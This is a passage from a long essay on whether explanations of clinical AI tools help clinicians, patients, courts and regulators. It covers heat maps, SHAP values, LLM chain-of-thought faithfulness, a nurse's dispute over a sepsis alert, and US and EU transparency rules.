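Grad-CAM is the most common heat map in medical imaging studies. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 20 of those studies used Grad-CAM.

An image network passes an X-ray through layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where one pattern appeared. To make a heat map, the software calculates how much the score for a condition such as pneumonia would rise if the values in each grid were slightly larger. It multiplies each grid by that amount, adds the grids together, enlarges the total to fit the X-ray and overlays it in colour.

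A map like this doesn't show which feature of the coloured area affected the model's output, so a red patch over the lower lung could reflect fluid, an old scar or a wire lying across the chest. Explanation methods can also produce reassuring results for untrained models, as they did in an experiment by Adebayo and others (2018), cited by Hatherley and colleagues.

### Reading an explanation and deciding better

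Clinicians can learn to read these explanations. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians real cases with and without SHAP values. Each made eight assessments, and they read the values correctly in 235 of 240. They reported a better understanding of the algorithm every time, and all 30 preferred the display with SHAP values.

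These results are about as good as this kind of study can produce, but Watson and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made better decisions about patients. Self-reported understanding is also a doubtful measure. In a study that Ud Din and colleagues rate highly, 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of AI output and often understood less than they thought.

The same review counts how often explanations had a positive effect in studies that measured it directly.

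| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians' trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnosis and other decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety when the AI may be wrong | 6 | 2 |

The figure for decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because some studies credit the explanation with gains that came from the prediction. For example, the review counts Jin and others (2024) as a positive result. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the other 0.8 could easily be chance. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed after seeing the heat map, 31% changed for the worse.

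Other careful studies in the review are no more encouraging. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer tool, and the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate than with the simplest display. When Carlile and others (2020) put a tool with heat maps into an emergency department, the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. The reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, so the many small studies with more favorable results deserve less weight.

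The effect of explanations can also differ greatly between people, which an average can hide. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The model's explanations were more informative than a plain heat map, because they matched parts of the image to similar parts of images from the model's training. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when participants saw the model's prediction, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation, but the second drop was not statistically significant. Some participants did worse with explanations than without.

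Each participant in that experiment had already judged 65 images with the model's predictions before seeing any explanations, so some of the small final improvement may have come from practice. The neurosurgeons also saw the heat maps last.

### When the advice is wrong

A much larger experiment, which the review leaves out, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Hospitalist reports that they worked in 13 American states and judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The AI estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see its predictions with an explanation, a heat map on the chest X-ray, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

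According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. Reasonably accurate predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions explained with heat maps raised it by 4.4. The researchers also trained models to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. When clinicians saw the biased predictions, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that it fell by 9.1 points when explanations were included, so the heat maps prevented little of the harm.

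The heat maps for the model that was biased by age did contain a clue, because they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice that the colours lay over bone, work out that bone density could stand for age, and then distrust a confident prediction, which most apparently did not do. The asthma rule was easier to catch because it was written in words and contradicted something every doctor knew.

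The experiment doesn't rule out that clinicians could learn to spot such a fault. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) describes six predictions for each clinician, which is hardly enough to become familiar with a model. But a hospital that installs heat maps as a safety measure without training staff would be doing much the same as the researchers did.

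Explanations have sometimes helped people reject wrong advice. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and others (2024), in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with predictions alone. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Radiologists can see and judge a lesion once a map points to it, which may be why the maps helped more there than in diagnosing respiratory failure, where doctors also have to consider the patient's history and blood tests.

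The kind of explanation seems to matter too. Ud Din and colleagues report that only two of the six studies of safety had clearly good results, and both used designs that make clinicians compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Both studies were small, with 10 and 16 participants. But in a study by Prinster and others (2024), summarized in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists did better when the AI pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical cases.

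If the benefit comes from making people weigh both sides, a hospital could get some of it from a nurse's chart review, without explaining the model.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that appear to lead to the answer. Doctors find this easier to read than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomized experiment in 2026 with 2,020 assessments by radiologists. Radiologists who saw a chain of thought were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw the model's diagnosis without reasons. A list of several possible diagnoses worked less well than the chain of thought.

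This is probably the best result for explanations in recent research, because it compares giving reasons with giving only an answer. It doesn't show whether doctors can tell when the reasons are bad. In another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could explain. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had seen a wrong AI prediction were right in about 34% of cases both before and after reading an explanation.

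Expertise may offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. When given explanations, including a language model's, lay people became more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

Even specialists can find a wrong answer convincing if it comes with a reference. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions before and after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. When their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they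 thought no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to think the source supported it. But the physicians had good reason to pay attention to sources, because the model was right on 93% of questions when most raters thought a source supported its answer and on 66% when they did not. Because source support is usually a reliable sign, the exceptions are harder to catch, as they are when a model has a good track record.

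A model's written reasons may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. Afolabi and colleagues tested this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) by giving models 100 medical exam questions and recording the steps they wrote. The researchers then blanked out one step at a time, reran the model, and counted a step as a cause of the answer if the answer changed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that only about one step in ten counted as a cause. Removing a step improved the answer about as often as it made it worse.

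The test probably misses some real causes. If a model uses two reasons that are each enough for a diagnosis, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Still, a doctor who assumes that each written step helped produce the answer will often be wrong. Checking the answer doesn't help her, because correct answers often had less faithful reasons than incorrect ones in the tests described in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026). This may be because a model that has effectively memorized an answer doesn't need the steps.

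This can be consistent with the radiologists' improvement, because a written chain of thought can name a finding that the radiologist then looks for on the scan. The finding can support the diagnosis whether or not it influenced the model, just like the details a Duke nurse took from a chart. The text is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the model has a hidden fault.

### Ersatz understanding

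Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that post-hoc explanations in general give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Like Rudin, they object that an explanation may not reflect how the model actually reached its output. People then interpret the reasons they are given to fit what they already believed. Changing a few pixels in a way nobody would notice can also produce a quite different explanation.

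This description best fits methods that build a simple imitation of the opaque model. SHAP values can come directly from the model's own predictions, such as the four percentages in the lactate example, and in that case they are true statements about how the model behaves. The nurse may still draw a false conclusion from them, as when she subtracts 12.5 points.

Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning but argue that they are still useful. Human experts also often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and other people rely on those reasons. Hatherley and colleagues claim that post-hoc explanations give clinicians a better functional understanding of the tool, help them make more accurate decisions with it, and help them justify those decisions.

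For functional understanding, they cite Wang and Yin (2021), a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. This partly answers Babic and colleagues, because ersatz understanding should not improve anyone's predictions. But someone who can predict what a tool will do may still not know when it will be wrong. The physician who recognized a false alarm from CONCERN knew both what the tool counted and that the patient needed extra paperwork, and an explanation could supply only the first.

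The claim about accuracy rests mainly on the study by Senoner and others. The neurosurgeons and sonographers did not clearly benefit from explanations. Explanations seem able to improve decisions in some tasks, but a hospital cannot assume they will do so in its own tasks.

The claim about justification is the weakest. An explanation of the score is not in itself a medical reason to treat the patient. Hatherley and colleagues accept that a good justification can differ from the real reason for a decision, but note a problem with insincere justifications. Their example is a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money when he is really worried about his own job. He will still reject it if the money becomes available. Similarly, a doctor who thinks that a lactate result produced a recommendation will expect the recommendation to change if the laboratory corrects the result,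 but it may not.

The comparison with human experts also helps the case for practice. People accept a colleague's imperfect reasons partly because they know the colleague's record and can ask further questions. Hatherley and colleagues themselves want clinicians to have regular opportunities to build skill in using AI. Some of the safeguards they recommend, such as having clinicians make their own judgement first or wait 30 seconds for the AI's advice, would work just as well with a tool that gives no explanations.

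### Explanations for people who look for faults

Developers and auditors can get more from the same explanations than clinicians can. Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers who use several approximations of a model to find ideas worth testing. An explanation that is wrong for one patient in ten could badly mislead a doctor, but an auditor can treat it as a lead and check it.

With the model that was biased by age, a clinician who sees one heat map with colour over the ribs may reasonably ignore it. An auditor who reviews 500 maps might notice that bone is repeatedly highlighted in elderly patients. She could then compare the model's predictions for older and younger patients with similar lungs to find out whether age was affecting them.

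The usual summary of SHAP values is not ideal for this work. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models in intensive care, found that researchers mostly used explanation methods to rank inputs by overall importance, and that few connected the results to what clinicians did. To rank the inputs, developers average the size of each input's contribution over all patients and ignore whether it raised or lowered the prediction. An auditor has to look at the direction as well, because such a ranking would show that asthma mattered to the pneumonia model but not the alarming fact that it lowered the predicted risk.

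Averages also hide faults in small groups. If an input raises the risk of one patient in a hundred by 20 points and doesn't change the risk of the others, its average contribution is 0.2 points, and it will appear near the bottom of the list. The auditor would need to look at that group separately, as a team counting correct alerts would.

Explanations are less helpful when nobody suspects a particular fault. Adebayo and others (2022), whom Hatherley and colleagues cite as evidence for the critics, found that explanations may fail to reveal misleading patterns that the user does not already know to look for. Staff may again be the best source of suspicions. After the Duke physician reported a problem involving patients with lung disease, for example, SHAP values for those patients might have helped an auditor find the cause by showing that the model was reacting to their fast breathing.

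### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether a month's experience with a tool would help clinicians more than an explanation. According to Ud Din and colleagues, no study of imaging had examined whether clinicians get better over time at judging when to rely on AI. Their review does not cover tools that use health records, such as Sepsis Watch.

A few hints suggest that experience and explanation partly overlap. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* mentions a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts gained nothing significant. Perhaps the experts already knew the information in the explanations. However, the study concerned experience in medicine rather than experience with the tool.

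Experience with AI may also matter. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 134 of 259 clinicians used a tool that withheld predictions likely to be wrong. When it withheld one, clinicians who had never used AI at work more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, as though the missing prediction meant that nothing was wrong. Those who had used AI did not show this pattern. The researchers could not assign past experience at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

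A proper test would randomly assign clinicians to four groups, who all see the same practice cases with the same tool. The first group gets only the tool's predictions. The second also gets explanations, the third instead learns the true diagnosis after each case, and the fourth gets both explanations and diagnoses. Everyone then judges new cases, some with wrong predictions. The main result would be how often each group accepts correct advice and how often it rejects wrong advice. Both rates matter because a group could reject more wrong advice simply by distrusting everything.

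Some of the wrong predictions should resemble errors from the practice cases, and others should be new kinds of error. Practice with feedback will probably work well on the familiar errors. Any advantage of explanations should appear on the new ones, which experience has not prepared anyone for.

A fifth group could receive false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to make them for a tool that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the list of how much each input contributed to the recommendation, so that each input was shown with another's contribution, and did not tell the doctors. If clinicians do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations does not help them.

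Such a trial would not need to be very large. To detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power, each group would need about 390 judgements on wrong predictions. If each clinician judged ten, that would take 39 clinicians per group, or about 195 in all. The trial would need somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, but Jabbour and colleagues recruited more than twice the 195.

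The third group would have an easier time than nurses on a ward, who often don't find out whether an alert was right. A hospital could then run a longer trial that randomly assigns whole wards to get either explanations or regular reports on what happened to the patients the tool flagged.

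## What patients, courts and regulators can ask to be told

A ward team could do very well in such a trial and still be unable to show others how it knows when to believe an alert. This matters little until a patient refuses the treatment or complains afterwards, a court has to decide whether a nurse acted reasonably, or a regulator has to decide how strictly to control the tool. Patients, courts and regulators have not worked with the tool, so they need something they can examine.

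### What patients want to know

*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) lists eleven questions that a patient might reasonably ask after a doctor has used AI advice in a diagnosis. (This is Søren Holm, not the Holm who named the Validation View.) The patient might ask why the doctor thinks she has the disease, what alternatives the doctor considered, whether the doctor followed the AI's advice, how good the AI is, who made it and whether it is racially biased. Only one of the eleven is a direct request for an explanation of the AI's advice, and one more is about what information the AI uses. A doctor could answer the other nine without knowing how the model works, although some answers require facts about its makers or its testing.

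Ploug and Holm see three common interests behind such questions. A patient facing a serious decision may want to know how certain the diagnosis is. The doctor then has to say how accurate the tool is and why she relied on it. A hospital that counts the tool's correct alerts can tell her how accurate it is.

Another patient is surprised by his diagnosis, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms received a different one. He needs to know why the doctor thinks he has this disease rather than his neighbour's. Ploug and Holm point out that doctors normally diagnose by comparing the possibilities, whereas most AI systems go straight from the data to a classification. The doctor's own reasoning may therefore be more useful to this patient than the model's.

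A third patient suspects that something is wrong with the process. If he doubts that staff know how to use the tool, he needs an account of how they learned to use it. That account will not reassure him if he distrusts the company that sells the tool.

Ploug and Holm also object, mistakenly, that explanation methods show how a model classifies patients in general, not why it classified a particular patient as it did. SHAP divides an individual patient's score among the inputs, and LIME, the method they discuss most, explains a single output by varying the inputs around it. Their broader point still holds, because a list of influential inputs leaves most of the eleven questions unanswered.

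A suspicious patient may want to contest the diagnosis as well as understand it. Ploug and Holm think that this can require a right to a second opinion, and that a model explanation will rarely affect the patient's grounds for objecting. But one of their own examples suggests otherwise. A patient learns that the model gives great weight to a certain test result, and knows that she has never had the test. She has found a possible error that experience on the ward would not have revealed, and she could find it only because someone told her what the model relied on. A second opinion might not have helped her, particularly if the second doctor started from the same tool's output.

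### When the patient's own signs are enough

As at Duke, a doctor can often justify a treatment by pointing to the patient's signs, such as a fever and an infected wound, without mentioning the tool's reasoning. The patient can check some of these signs, and another doctor can check the rest.

A doctor's clinical understanding cannot justify a recommendation when the patient has no signs of disease yet. If a doctor recommends chemotherapy only because a model predicts that the cancer will return, the doctor can say how accurate the model has been for similar patients, and some patients will accept that. But a patient who asks why her own risk is high is asking how the model reached its figure, because nothing else produced it.

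It also fails when a score leads to less care. If a hospital used the pneumonia model to send home a patient with asthma, her clinical signs would be a reason to keep her in hospital, and the doctor would have to explain why the score outweighed them.

Honesty also matters when a patient asks why a doctor suddenly came to examine him. If a red card alert prompted the visit and a nurse then found a cough in the chart, the cough is a genuine medical reason for a test, but it isn't why the doctor came. The doctor can easily avoid misleading him by mentioning the alert.

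### Reasons owed to citizens

Some philosophers defend the demand for explanation on political grounds. They start from the idea of public reason, associated with John Rawls, that those who exercise power over people should justify it with reasons that citizens who disagree about religion and morality could all accept. Medical decisions affect people's most important interests. These philosophers argue that if hospitals owe people reasons for such decisions, they may use only AI that someone can explain.

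*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) rejects this argument. It contends that a political demand for explainable AI faces the same objections as the medical one, for instance that unexplainable models are often more accurate and that doctors' own decisions are often opaque. A health service can also meet the standards of public reason when it decides whether to use an opaque tool. On the most plausible version of the argument, citizens can demand to know why the service permits the tool, and it can answer without explaining the model.

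A public body could probably justify permitting an opaque tool by publishing its trial results, its comparison with other tools and its reasons for accepting the remaining errors, much as it would in an institutional explanation. But a patient who is refused a scarce treatment because the tool predicts she is unlikely to survive has a further complaint. She may accept that the tool saves more lives than any alternative and still think it has made a mistake about her. To pursue that complaint, she needs at least the information the model used about her, so that she can correct it. Public reason may not require a full account of the network, but it is hard to see how an appeal could be fair if she cannot see those inputs.

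### A nurse who refused

Clinicians also have to give each other reasons, sometimes within seconds. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, as recounted by Adam Hart, a nurse there.

A few years ago, Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. But Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were already failing, and he warned that her body might not cope with so much fluid, which could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raised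 her blood pressure without adding fluid.

The hospital would not comment on the case, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The alert may have been correct, since dialysis patients can have sepsis too. An explanation of the score would therefore probably not have settled the argument. If the screen had listed low blood pressure as the main factor, the charge nurse might have seen it as another reason to give fluids. The danger came from going straight from an alert to a standard treatment, and Hart recognized it because he knew what fluids can do to a dialysis patient.

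An outsider could check Hart's reason. A judge could read in the record that the woman had a dialysis catheter, and an expert witness could explain why it mattered. Other nurses rely on signs that are harder to show. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American that she often has a feeling about a patient that may come from how the skin looks or feels. She may be right as often as Hart, but if she overruled a tool on that basis and the patient died, she would have little evidence to give a court. It would help if she had written down at the time what she noticed and whom she told.

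Hart's knowledge would have been useless if he had given in. At Duke, an alert required only a phone call, and a physician then chose the treatment. In Nevada, the alert led to an order, so a nurse who disagreed had to disobey. The hospital told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement, but such a general statement is little help to a nurse during an argument. A rule that any nurse may pause a protocol and call a physician would help more. Staff also need time to assess alerts. An intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet the bedside staff had to assess every one.

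### Who takes the blame

Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of the person who is blamed when an automated system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's use, the nearest human absorbs the blame and the system is protected, even though that person may have had little control over it.

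Hart could have ended up in that position whatever he did. If he had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, an inquiry might have asked why he ignored a catheter in plain view. If he had refused and she had died of sepsis, it might have asked why he defied both an alert and an instruction. An inquiry could easily overlook the people who chose the tool and wrote the protocol, because they were not in the room.

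Model explanations could expose clinicians to blame as easily as protect them, because a hospital can argue that a nurse who saw the factors behind a score should have noticed that one was wrong. A record of how the alert came to trigger fluids would protect her better. It would show who made that decision, what exceptions they allowed and whether staff had warned them about the risk, so some of the questions would go to the people who had more control.

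Staff can also ask for reasons before anything goes wrong. When UC Davis Health planned to introduce BioButton, a sensor that patients wear on the chest, Beebe used the nurses' union contract to request a formal discussion. The nurses wanted to know how well the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. She says managers had few clear answers. The hospital stopped using the device after a trial of about a year and said its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

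### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that advises clinicians. Congress exempted part of this software in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions that software must meet to be exempt:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
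2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the tool's inputs and intended patients and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The description should include enough about the data and results for a clinician to judge whether they apply to her own patients. The tool's output should also include relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations also cover proprietary and complex software, but they are not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

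In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the fourth condition, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, its labelling describes its purpose and users, and clinicians have plenty of time to consider its suggestions. It fails because clinicians cannot tell what information it used, whether its training and validation data were properly independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

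A hospital could not fill these gaps by documenting years of careful use. Its records might show that the suggestions were usually good, but the condition concerns what the software and its labelling let a clinician review. Most of the missing facts are about how the software was developed and tested. The exception is the influential variables, because naming them means explaining the output. A list like the one SHAP produces might satisfy the condition on this point, although the experiments with clinicians give little reason to expect it to help them catch errors.

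The FDA treats software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device, however well its maker explains it, because the alert supports an urgent decision and the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its basis. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts. It would regulate an otherwise identical tool that predicted such an event within the next 24 hours, because of the same urgency.

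The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency cites only one article, from 2004, to support this concern. The concern is still reasonable, because biased predictions made clinicians considerably less accurate in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, although it did not test the effect of urgency.

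Developers can lawfully sell a tool that fails the test, such as an opaque sepsis tool, if they meet the requirements for devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. The fourth condition is therefore a requirement for avoiding device regulation and does not create a general right to an explanation.

More developers may now try to meet the condition. According to Cooley, the FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation, while the 2026 version accepts a single one in some cases and no longer rules out risk scores. This could put more clinicians in a moral crumple zone. If a tool is exempt from regulation because a clinician can review its reasons, lawyers may later ask why she didn't notice that those reasons were bad.

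### The end of a federal disclosure rule

Until late 2026, another American rule gave hospitals some of the facts needed for an institutional explanation. It covered predictive tools supplied with federally certified health record software. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had until the end of 2024 to provide a plain-language description of each tool that users could open from within the software. The description had to state who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, which uses were outside its scope, and what data it was trained and tested on. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 required items in all. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label in a letter defending the rule.

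The rule did not require developers to explain individual scores. A hospital also could not have replaced the label with a record of its own practice, because nurses cannot tell from alerts which patients a company used for training.

These requirements end on 28 December 2026 under a final rule published in October by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme. The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it went ahead with this change. The American Hospital Association had asked it not to, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5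 proposed rule* (2026).

ONC argues that such requirements take developers' resources away from innovation. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports the government's estimate that the whole rule will save more than $1.5 billion. Some of that cost will presumably shift to hospitals, which will have to ask each vendor for the information or do more testing themselves.

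Developers of predictive tools may still have duties under their customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws, which the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises them to check. A large hospital can write the old list of disclosures into its next contract, but a small one may lack the bargaining power to do so.

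### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies many medical tools as "high-risk". Article 13 requires developers to make such a system "sufficiently transparent" for its deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is a person or organization, such as a hospital, that uses the system under its own authority. The developer must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, the instructions should include facts about the training data and information that helps explain the output.

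Lawyers disagree about how much transparency is enough. Desmoulin (2024), in *The black box and the physician*, asks whether Article 13 might rule out tools based on deep learning. Alternatively, medical AI might comply if its developers disclose its design, purpose, data and validation, with regulators weighing risks against benefits as they do for other health products. The second reading seems more plausible to me, because the Act asks for information that helps to explain outputs only "where appropriate", which would make little sense if it required an explanation of every output. Under either reading, developers must give hospitals information about the model, and a hospital's record of good practice cannot replace that information.

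The second reading also fits better with what clinicians told Desmoulin. She drew on 15 interviews with professionals in French cancer care and on questionnaires from seven neurologists, all of them involved in developing medical AI. They cared much more about training data and validation than about an algorithm's internal logic. One radiologist called a mammography tool "a little more open" than another because its makers explained what its score meant. A score of 63% for a circled area meant that 63% of such images in their database had been cancer. This describes the tool's record with similar images but doesn't explain how the tool works internally.

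Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output and decide not to follow it. Documented practice counts for more under this article. A hospital could show that it trains staff on the tool's known errors, records when they overrule it and lets a nurse in Hart's position stop a protocol. It would still need the developer to tell it about limits that nobody on its wards has encountered.

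These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. But this right applies only to decisions made without real human involvement, and doctors normally make the final decision about treatment. As Desmoulin explains, lawyers also dispute whether the right covers an explanation of a particular decision or only general information about the system.

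Article 86 of the AI Act comes closer to what a patient might want. It lets a person seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as the triage of emergency patients, so many diagnostic tools fall outside it.

Of these provisions, documented practice could best satisfy Article 86. Suppose a hospital's records show that an alert prompted a nurse to read the chart, that she found a fever and a rising heart rate, and that a physician examined the patient and decided to treat. The hospital could then describe the tool's part in the decision accurately without explaining the score. But if the records show only that the patient got a low score and was sent to the back of the queue, the score is the main element of the decision,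 and the hospital can tell the patient little about why unless it can say what the score was based on.
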